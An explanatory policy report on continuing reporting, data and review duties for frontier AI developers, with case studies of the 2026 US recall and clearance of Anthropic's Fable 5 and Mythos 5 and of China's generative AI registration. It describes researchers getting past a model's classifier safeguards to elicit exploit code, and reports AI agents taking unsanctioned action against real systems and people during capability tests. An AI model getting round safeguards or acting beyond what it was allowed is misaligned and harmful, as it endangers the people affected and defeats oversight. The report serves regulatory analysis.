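# Reporting, data and review duties on frontier AI developers after a model is cleared for release

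## What continuing duties are and why regulators attach them

A continuing duty is an obligation to report, supply data or submit to review that continues after a product reaches the market. Drug companies have such duties for medicines they already sell, and factories have them for the wastewater they discharge. Several governments now place them on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

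A general-purpose model can do many tasks, such as writing, programming and answering questions, and other companies build products on it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, treat frontier models as general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. Legislators need a threshold that companies can check for themselves, and they usually base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. California's 2025 statute sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, while EU law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25. Laws often add a revenue test so that the heavier duties fall on large developers. Compute is only a proxy for danger. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, refer to danger directly, defining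 frontier models as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety.

### Why an assessment made before release goes out of date

Developers can change most frontier models after release, whereas a kettle maker has little control over a kettle once it is sold. Most frontier models stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers reach them through an app or a connection that lets other companies' software send requests. The developer can replace the model with a new version overnight, give it access to a web browser, or loosen or tighten its safeguards, which are the filters and training that make it refuse dangerous requests. Other developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has downloaded them can then alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

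The product in use may differ from the one that was assessed. Even if the model has not changed, an assessment can miss risks because the tests never covered what people went on to do with it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a frontier system's capabilities depend on context, on how users word their requests, and on the tools and other software around it. They also find that methods for foreseeing misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, add the case of two AI systems that interact with each other. Testing a model on high-school exam questions reveals little about the harms such interactions could cause.

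Even thorough testing misses some weaknesses. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts worded to get past a model's safeguards. It also cites a March 2023 incident in which some OpenAI users could temporarily see other users' chat histories.

Harm can also come before release. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, may begin well before the public launch, and testing also starts before then. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers described AI agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The Institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A duty that starts only at release would not cover any of these events.

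### Approvals, statutory duties and voluntary commitments

In an approval system, a developer needs government approval to release a model or keep it available. This approval may be called a licence, a clearance or a registration. The authority can attach permit conditions to it, and a company that breaks one risks a penalty or the loss of the permit. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed this kind of regulation for frontier AI, based on certifying models. The closest actual cases are the US Commerce Department's letter clearing two Anthropic models and China's registration of generative AI services.

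Some statutes impose duties without requiring approval, so the developer decides for itself whether to launch and must report afterwards. In the EU, for instance, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how. The authority has no permit to withdraw, so it relies on fines and whatever supervisory powers the statute gives it.

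Voluntary commitments have neither kind of backing, so a developer that stopped cooperating would break no law. Several leading developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations, as Kolt and colleagues describe. The UK AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

Most AI regimes either impose statutory duties without requiring approval or rely on arrangements that a developer can decline. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Much of the rest is government guidance, which in some places is not optional in practice. A Japanese expert told Schwab's team that recipients of ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey", and a bank that ignores its supervisor's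 guidance can expect the supervisor to raise the matter at their next meeting.

### What sets a duty off, and what the developer hands over

A periodic report is due at set intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong. It gives the authority a baseline, and a missing one is easy to notice, but a fault that appears a week after the filing can go unreported for months. An incident report reduces that delay because its deadline runs from a defined harmful or dangerous event. Its usefulness depends heavily on how the event is defined and whether someone in the company recognises it.

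A developer must file a change notice when the model, its safeguards or its use changes enough to put the earlier assessment in doubt. If the developer decides what counts as "enough", how well the duty works depends on that judgement. The authority may also have the power to request information at any time. This is the only trigger the authority controls, but it has to know what to ask for.

The same trigger can require a company to report, hand over data or undergo an independent review. A report is the company's own account of events. Data, such as activity logs or raw test results, let the authority draw its own conclusions if it has staff who can interpret them. In an independent review, someone outside the company assesses the model, the company's conduct or its records. After one serious incident, a company could have to send a short notice within days, then provide logs, and then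 undergo an outside examination.

Regulators also have to decide who should receive the information and who should send it. Kolt and colleagues would give details of training runs and applications only to governments. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive information on risks, incidents and safeguards, but developers would receive it only if they contribute reports themselves. Kolt and colleagues concede that the two categories overlap, because a technique that makes a model safer may also be a valuable capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours requiring developers to report adverse events and letting the people and companies that use the models report them voluntarily. It argues that regulators learn from such reports about harms that have already happened and risks that nobody anticipated.

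### Three kinds of data after release

Stein and Dunlop identify three kinds of information one could learn about a released model, each held by different parties.

*Model integration and usage* covers which companies have built a model into their products, and in which sectors and countries. The developer and the cloud company that runs the model hold much of this information. If it showed that hospitals or power companies had come to depend on one model, a regulator could demand more of that model's developer. Commercial secrecy is an obstacle to sharing it, but Stein and Dunlop cite a precedent from the UK, where card companies continuously send anonymised payment data to the national statistics office.

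*Application usage* information covers how people use products built on the model, including flagged misuse, how well safeguards work in practice and the activity logs of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Companies that run the applications see most of this information. It is the most sensitive of the three types because government scanning of private conversations with an AI system would limit political freedom. Stein and Dunlop mention narrower options, such as sampling usage data or monitoring only businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries.

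*Impacts and incidents* covers harms, near misses and wider effects, such as those on employment, and why they occurred. A model may have affected a rejected job applicant without its developer ever hearing of the case. According to Stein and Dunlop, companies often hold records they could simply disclose, but lack information that someone would have to go out and assess.

Experience in other industries gives some reason for caution about what this data achieves. According to the essay, incident reporting in healthcare works best when combined with standardised corrective action, and accident investigation has sharply cut transport deaths only in high-income countries.

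### When a company reports on itself

Most continuing duties rely on self-reported data, which the regulated company measures, selects and sends itself. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) gives the standard economic account of when a company will report bad news. Arun Malik published an independent analysis, on pollution, in 1993.

Let R be what it costs the company to report an event. Let S be the penalty if the company conceals the event and the authority finds out, and p the chance that it does find out. Concealment then costs pS on average, and a company that looks only to its own costs reports when

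R < pS.

When the two are equal, Kaplow and Shavell assume the company tells the truth. They state the rule for deliberate harmful acts but note that it also holds for accidents, such as an unplanned discharge of a pollutant. In their model, R is only the sanction on those who report themselves. A developer would also count lawsuits, bad press and its engineers' time.

Suppose users have bypassed a model's safeguards and obtained help with breaking into computer networks, and so far only the developer knows. The figures in the table are invented.

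| Case | R | p | S | pS | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2 million | 10% | $10 million | $1 million | Conceal |
| Better detection | $2 million | 25% | $10 million | $2.5 million | Report |
| Heavier penalty | $2 million | 10% | $30 million | $3 million | Report |
| Leniency for reporters | $0.8 million | 10% | $10 million | $1 million | Report |

Under the starting assumptions, the developer saves an average of $1 million by not reporting. Reporting would become the less expensive choice if the probability of detection, p, rose above 20 percent, or if p stayed at 10 percent and the penalty rose above $20 million.

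Threatening a heavier penalty costs the authority nothing as long as the threat works, and the optimal scheme in the paper sets the penalty, S, as high as possible. But statutes cap fines. With a cap of $10 million in the example, the authority has to improve detection or lower R instead.

Leniency lowers R, but it also weakens a company's incentive to prevent an event, because the company pays less if it reports one. Kaplow and Shavell therefore set the reporter's sanction equal to pS, here $1 million. The developer faces the same expected cost as before, so its incentive to take care stays the same, and the authority learns of the event without looking for it. The authority can then use its inspectors on companies that did not report. In the version of the model with several kinds of harmful act, it should most often examine the companies that claim to have nothing to report.

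In Kaplow and Shavell's view, actual rules do not follow this advice very closely, because the reduction for those who come forward is often modest even where punishment is far from certain. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes reforms for AI that correspond closely to the three variables. Protecting developers that report from liability would lower R, sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting would raise S, and auditors approved by the regulator would raise p.

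The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy provides some evidence on what companies disclose in return for leniency. The policy reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared violations disclosed under the policy with those detected by the agency's ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically relatively minor, and they involved reporting more often and emissions less often than the detected ones. Companies may disclose small violations and hide large ones, or companies willing to audit themselves may have fewer large violations to find. The comparison alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

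The inequality describes only a company that already knows about the event, but a company cannot report what it has not looked for. Kaplow and Shavell mention a firm unaware that one of its chemicals is a regulated toxic substance, and *Environmental Self-Auditing*, a study of the incentives to discover harm, observes that technical rules make it hard even for the regulated company to know whether it complies.

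A developer can also save money by not looking for incidents. In the earlier case with the $30 million penalty, a developer that knows of the event reports it, at a cost of $2 million. Suppose that a developer that never looked, and so never knew, would face only $5 million if the authority discovered the event. At p = 10 percent, its expected cost is $0.5 million, so it does better not to look, leaving aside the benefit of fixing the fault early. Raising the penalty for knowing concealment would not change this. An incident-reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor, or with outsiders who look for incidents. *From Principles to Rules* suggests that regulators could require developers to open a channel through which outsiders report the vulnerabilities they find, much as Google already pays people who find flaws in its AI products.

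### How common the duties are

The mapping by Schwab and colleagues, a working paper with data up to 30 July 2026, covers 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from nineteen countries and the EU. It counts individual provisions and records whom each one applies to and how binding it is. It shows what the texts require, but not whether anybody complies. Wider inventories, such as the OECD's with its 89 state profiles, often list only which laws and policies a state has.

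Incident reporting duties are patchy. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own, although two of those, France and Germany, are bound by the EU's. The other ten have 27 provisions between them. Nineteen of the 27 state no consequence for failing to report, so S in the model is zero as far as the text goes. Only six set a deadline in hours or days, and only three combine a deadline with a consequence. Two of those three are in EU law, and the other is in a Brazilian resolution on the use of AI in the courts. India deliberately left penalties out of two of its texts to encourage early disclosure. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning would support that choice only if concealment were still punished in some way.

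Nine of the provisions place the duty on the company that provides the model or system. Three of those nine are binding and in force, all from the EU. No jurisdiction in the sample has a binding duty to report near misses. South Korea's voluntary guidance for the financial sector comes closest, since it calls for firms to report when an incident *may* occur.

Monitoring is harder to count because the mapping groups it with prohibitions. Eighteen jurisdictions have at least one provision in that category, though Chile has them only in a bill that has not passed. Of the 183 provisions, 127 forbid something and 56 impose duties to monitor or detect incidents. More than half of the prohibitions do not specify how breaches would be detected. The texts that do most often leave monitoring to the regulated company, and only 14 percent of them identify anyone else to do it. Evaluation is similar.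 Of the 136 evaluation provisions, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice between the two.

Every reporting duty in the sample also covers only one organisation, so a developer reports on its own model and a bank on its own systems. If the same failure appeared in models from several developers, no body in any of the twenty jurisdictions would be responsible for combining the reports.

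## United States: the clearance of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 an export-control order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic, an American AI developer, to switch off its two newest models three days after releasing them. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, citing the company's agreement to keep reporting on the models. Congress had passed no law for clearing AI models, so Anthropic's continuing duties come from a letter from the Commerce Secretary and promises the company published.

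### Release and recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is meant for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was given only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic ranks Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the company first shared a Mythos model with a limited group in April, warning that this ability made it too risky to distribute more widely.

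Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block requests or answers that look harmful. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past these safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report, and at 5:21 pm on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

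Bloomberg saw a copy of Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without an individual licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

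Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter, though he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could get around the safeguards. That fear has some logic, because Fable 5 without its safeguards is a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to offer the public. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. If those requests came before 12 June, officials had tried persuasion first.

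Anthropic complied with the directive to suspend access but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one particular behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range. The company argued that the government had evidence only of a narrow jailbreak, and that no developer can yet prevent those. It said that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on such grounds would, if the same standard were applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it did so through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

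Anthropic later gave the same tasks to weaker models, and several of them found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, reproduced the one demonstration of an exploit. If those results are right, the recall withdrew a product, but the capability it had demonstrated was still available in other models. However, Anthropic had the most to gain from these results, and they cover only what the Amazon researchers happened to elicit, so they cannot show how much further somebody else might have pushed the same technique.

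On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, what criteria the department would use to lift the controls, and who would decide.

The models had been tested before release. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations helped it probe Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. This testing did not establish how the parties should respond to a narrow bypass once the model was in use.

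### Clearance in two steps

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, became available again first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that it could go to "certain trusted partners", which Bove puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. He also exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 may have had to wait because an open service is harder to control than a short list of known recipients. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that Lutnick also mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for assessing the security of AI models.

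Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier in consultation with the government. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But it also stops more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

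Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In a letter quoted in *Trump administration lifts export bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5*, he based the decision on a fresh evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented". Diversion here means the technology ending up with a foreign military or intelligence service. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick wrote in a social media post, reproduced in GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

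"Approve" describes the practical effect of the department's decision better than its legal form. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic needed a licence to offer the models to foreigners. The department never granted one for Fable 5 and instead removed the requirement. Anthropic therefore holds no permit that the department could revoke, and officials would have to impose a new requirement to stop the models again.

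### The terms of the 30 June letter

Lutnick named Anthropic's undertakings as the basis for lifting the controls. Cybersecurity News (2026) lists three of them:

- to look for security risks proactively and report them;
- to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models;
- to disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

The first condition requires monitoring as well as reporting, so Anthropic could not meet it by waiting to be told of problems. The second covers models that did not yet exist, which is unusual for a condition on the release of two specific models. The third requires something like an incident report, but the published accounts of the letter give neither a deadline nor a definition of malicious activity.

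The department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic fails to meet these obligations or if circumstances change. The second ground could weaken Anthropic's incentive to report problems. Even if Anthropic met its obligations by promptly reporting a serious bypass, officials could treat the discovery as a change of circumstances and restrict the model.

By Kaplow and Shavell's rule, Anthropic would report when R is less than pS. Let L be the cost to Anthropic of another shutdown and q the chance that an honest report brings one about. If the government always responds to a discovered concealment with a shutdown too, then R = qL and S = L, and the condition becomes

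q < p.

If officials would shut the model down after one honest report in four, reporting saves Anthropic money only when the company puts the chance of discovery above 25 percent. That threshold stays the same however costly a shutdown would be, but a promise not to restrict a model over bypasses that the developer reports and fixes would lower it. This calculation leaves out the company's other costs and its own wish to prevent harm. The chance of discovery may also be fairly high, since in June the government learned of the bypass through the work of another company's researchers.

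### Anthropic's four published commitments

On the day of the letter Anthropic published four commitments of its own. They overlap with Lutnick's terms without matching them.

The company promised to give designated government partners early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help with the tests. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and hand over its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. Finally, it promised to provide teams and computing power for joint research and to work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

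| Commitment | Deadline | Measure | Checker | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for testing | Before broad release; no number of days | None for which models qualify | Government evaluators test what they receive; none for models left out | None stated |
| Notice of jailbreaks and misuse | "Quickly"; threat reports before publication | None for "significant" | Government partners can test new safeguards; none for unreported cases | None stated, but Commerce could reimpose licensing under its letter |
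| Joint research | None | No amount of staff or computing power | None | None stated |
| Common industry standard | None | None | None | None stated |

Only the promise to notify is clearly a continuing duty for models already in use. Its weak point is that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as "significant". The company has proposed a way of scoring jailbreaks that could tighten the definition. Each jailbreak would receive four scores: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A score above an agreed level could then trigger a deadline for reporting the jailbreak. So far, Anthropic intends the scores to guide how fast developers respond. It is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, some of which would have to report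 under it if it became a rule.

The four commitments do not include a general duty to notify the government of changes. Anthropic says it will keep refining the new classifier so that it blocks fewer harmless requests. This could also let some harmful requests through, and the company has not promised to tell the government when it relaxes a safeguard. The 99 percent figure could have served as a permit condition, with a duty to report if the rate fell below it, but the published commitments do not use it that way.

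The government could also ask for data that Anthropic holds. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, a policy it says puts it at some disadvantage with customers. The government is to receive finished threat intelligence reports that the company prepares itself, but the commitments include no provision for access to the underlying records. Outside researchers can now submit suspected jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. Anthropic receives the submissions and decides which are significant enough to pass on.

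### Whether export law fits a hosted model

The department's power to reimpose restrictions on the models depends on a disputed reading of export law. The law firm Mayer Brown explains the problem in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

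No copy of the model leaves the country when a customer abroad uses Fable 5. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the bureau lacks that authority now.

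Mayer Brown raises two further difficulties. The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, although a January 2025 rule had covered model weights. The regulation on military intelligence also names specific countries, while Lutnick's order covered every foreign person. The firm nonetheless accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities give the department's finding of risk a factual basis, though the risk could be real without the statute covering it.

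Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, partly on the ground that it exceeded the department's statutory authority. The four House members asked whether officials had followed the interagency and public notice process the 2018 act sets for emerging technologies. Lutnick withdrew the controls, which made the models available again but left both questions unresolved. If a court rejected his reading of the law, the reserved right to reimpose licensing, which is the only sanction behind Anthropic's reporting duties, would lose most of its force.

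### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 without being ordered to. After OpenAI showed officials what the model could do, the administration asked it to limit the release. On 26 June it launched the model as a preview for a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI described the limits as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the go-ahead for a broad launch.

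The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, recounts both episodes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and argues that after the action against Anthropic, a request from the White House carried an implied threat. OpenAI limited its launch two weeks after the recall, which is consistent with that argument but is not direct evidence of why OpenAI agreed. The think tank worries most that, without published rules, an administration could abuse its power by favouring a company in which the president's family had invested, or by giving one political party early access to a model and refusing it to the other. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

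Lutnick's letter attached reporting terms to the release of Anthropic's models, but the accounts of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launch describe only a delay and a go-ahead, with no continuing duties.

### The executive order and its unpublished framework

Ten days before the recall, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which appeared to rule out licensing. The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber operations. A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose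 together which partners get early access.

Trump added that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from treating the framework as a source of licensing power, but it does not affect their powers under other statutes, such as the export law Lutnick used.

Although participation is voluntary, Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking and may never learn the results, because officials need share them only "as appropriate". A developer's model could therefore become a covered model even if the developer submitted nothing.

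The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also notes that earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that includes CAISI, access to major Anthropic and OpenAI models before and after public release. The order provides for access only before release.

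Agencies had until 1 August to finish the AI framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official said they had met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents. Only participating companies were to receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

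*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports some of the unpublished framework's terms, as described by people briefed on the White House meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs, and employees would have limited access to them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Fortune, 2026) interprets "employees" as the developer's own staff. If so, the review would also restrict internal deployment.

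The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that it does not restrict them once released. Fortune notes that this leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Smaller American developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed products that appear to have government approval.

None of the reported terms requires a developer to send anything after the 30 days end. A secret framework might contain such a duty, but outsiders could not tell whether a company had complied with it.

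### A bill for mandatory review

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want to replace the voluntary review with a compulsory one. Gottheimer announced their American AI Security Act on 18 September and they introduced it on 10 November, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The House referred it to two committees. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to stand in for the government.

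Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the regulations and the NSA would carry out the reviews. A developer would have to provide the model and information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, and the developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. This would be a full approval requirement, based on a statute rather than a contested reading of export law.

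If officials missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. This rule would protect companies from an indefinite hold like the one Anthropic faced in June, when nobody had told it how long the controls would last. But the public would bear the risk of an understaffed agency, and if many models were due for release at once, some could reach the market without a completed review.

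The bill's second trigger would require a developer to return to the NSA before deploying a model that it had substantially modified. The voluntary framework has no reported equivalent. This requirement would serve partly as a change notice, but its effect would depend largely on how the regulations define "substantially" and on whether the developer or the agency applies the definition. MeriTalk describes no periodic or incident report among the bill's requirements. The discovery of a bypass like the one the Amazon researchers found would not by itself trigger a new review, because a bypass does not modify the model.

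## China: registration of generative AI services and the duties that follow

A company that wants to offer a chatbot or image generator to the public in mainland China must register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Chinese registration follows published rules and covers hundreds of services, whereas the American clearance rested on letters to a single company. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 services by the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, a commercial guide, counts 988 by 30 June 2026.

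### Who must register, and how

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued the main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in July 2023 (English text in AGORA). Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which roughly means services that could influence what the public thinks or bring people together to act. It has no compute or revenue threshold, so it can cover a small company's chatbot as well as a frontier model. The Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they don't cover internal deployment.

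Providers usually have to file the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the provincial office, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call "dual filing".

The algorithm filing comes from 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which posts or videos a user sees. The English text is in *Translation* by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022). A provider has ten working days from launch to submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment report. If the documents are complete, the authority must accept the filing within 30 working days.

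The second filing is much harder. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous author, describes the process in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. The company assesses its own service and submits a report, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials test accounts to try the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Some of the lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the testing. Nobody outside knows exactly what the testers ask, but everyone interviewed expected them to concentrate on content.

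An application that only calls a registered model through an API can register through a lighter process with the local or provincial authority, which gives it a launch number. AppInChina counts 598 such registrations by the end of June 2026.

### Registration or licence

Bit Wise quotes two scholars who disagree about how close registration is to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that lawyers have observed that many companies need only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

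For a public chatbot, registration works as an approval. The wording of the rules supports Zhang, because the algorithm filing is due after launch and the interim measures require a permit only where another law does. But the lawyers' accounts of testing before launch support Sheehan, and Bit Wise concludes that regulators can keep a model offline.

It is harder to tell how often officials use this power, because the CAC publishes only successful filings and a company cannot formally fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. In May 2024 the news outlet 36kr estimated that about 45 percent of China's 305 models had been registered, but academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them.

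### Duties after registration

The 2022 provisions and the 2023 interim measures together create five main continuing duties.

| Trigger | What the provider must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Filed information changes | Update the algorithm filing | 10 working days |
| The service closes | Cancel the filing | 20 working days |
| The provider discovers illegal content | Stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities | "Promptly" |
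| The provider discovers users acting illegally | Warn, restrict or cut them off, keep records and report | None stated |
| The authority inspects the service | Explain the training data and algorithms, and supply data and technical help | As the authority requires |

Providers must tell Chinese officials, if asked, where training data came from and how workers labelled it. This gives officials more than the finished threat reports that Anthropic promised the US government. The officials must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

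Providers must keep records of illegal content and user misconduct, but neither text sets a retention period. The interim measures also forbid providers from unlawfully keeping inputs that identify a user, so they cannot store everything for a possible inspection.

Neither text requires a periodic report. Providers must report illegal content only once they discover it, which could give them a reason not to look. Several things weaken that incentive. Providers must run a complaints channel, users can complain directly to the authorities, and officials can question a public chatbot themselves. A forbidden answer on a public service is therefore probably more likely to be detected than a failure known only to the developer's engineers.

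A provider that fails to update its algorithm filing faces a warning and an order to correct it. If it refuses, or the case is serious, it faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Even the maximum, roughly $14,000, would hardly trouble a large developer. Filing false material can lead to the same fine and to cancellation of the filing. Suspension is a far larger threat to a company with millions of users, and the interim measures allow officials to suspend a service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious.

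### What the security standard measures

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, gives companies a method for the self-assessment. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A standards catalogue, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), classes the standard as recommended, so it is not binding as the interim measures are. But its drafters intended it to support registration and testing, and official reviewers can use it as a reference.

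The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals. The remaining two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

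A company builds three banks of test questions and draws random samples from them:

| Test | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

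The third test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The test's questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The company must update all three question banks at least once a month. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least once a week.

These figures are unusually specific, but the 90 percent mark is an average over all the risks. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain only 50 on a given risk, or 2.5 percent. A model that failed all 50 and passed the rest would score about 97.5 percent. The company also writes its own questions. The standard sets no interval for repeating the whole assessment, even though the questions change monthly.

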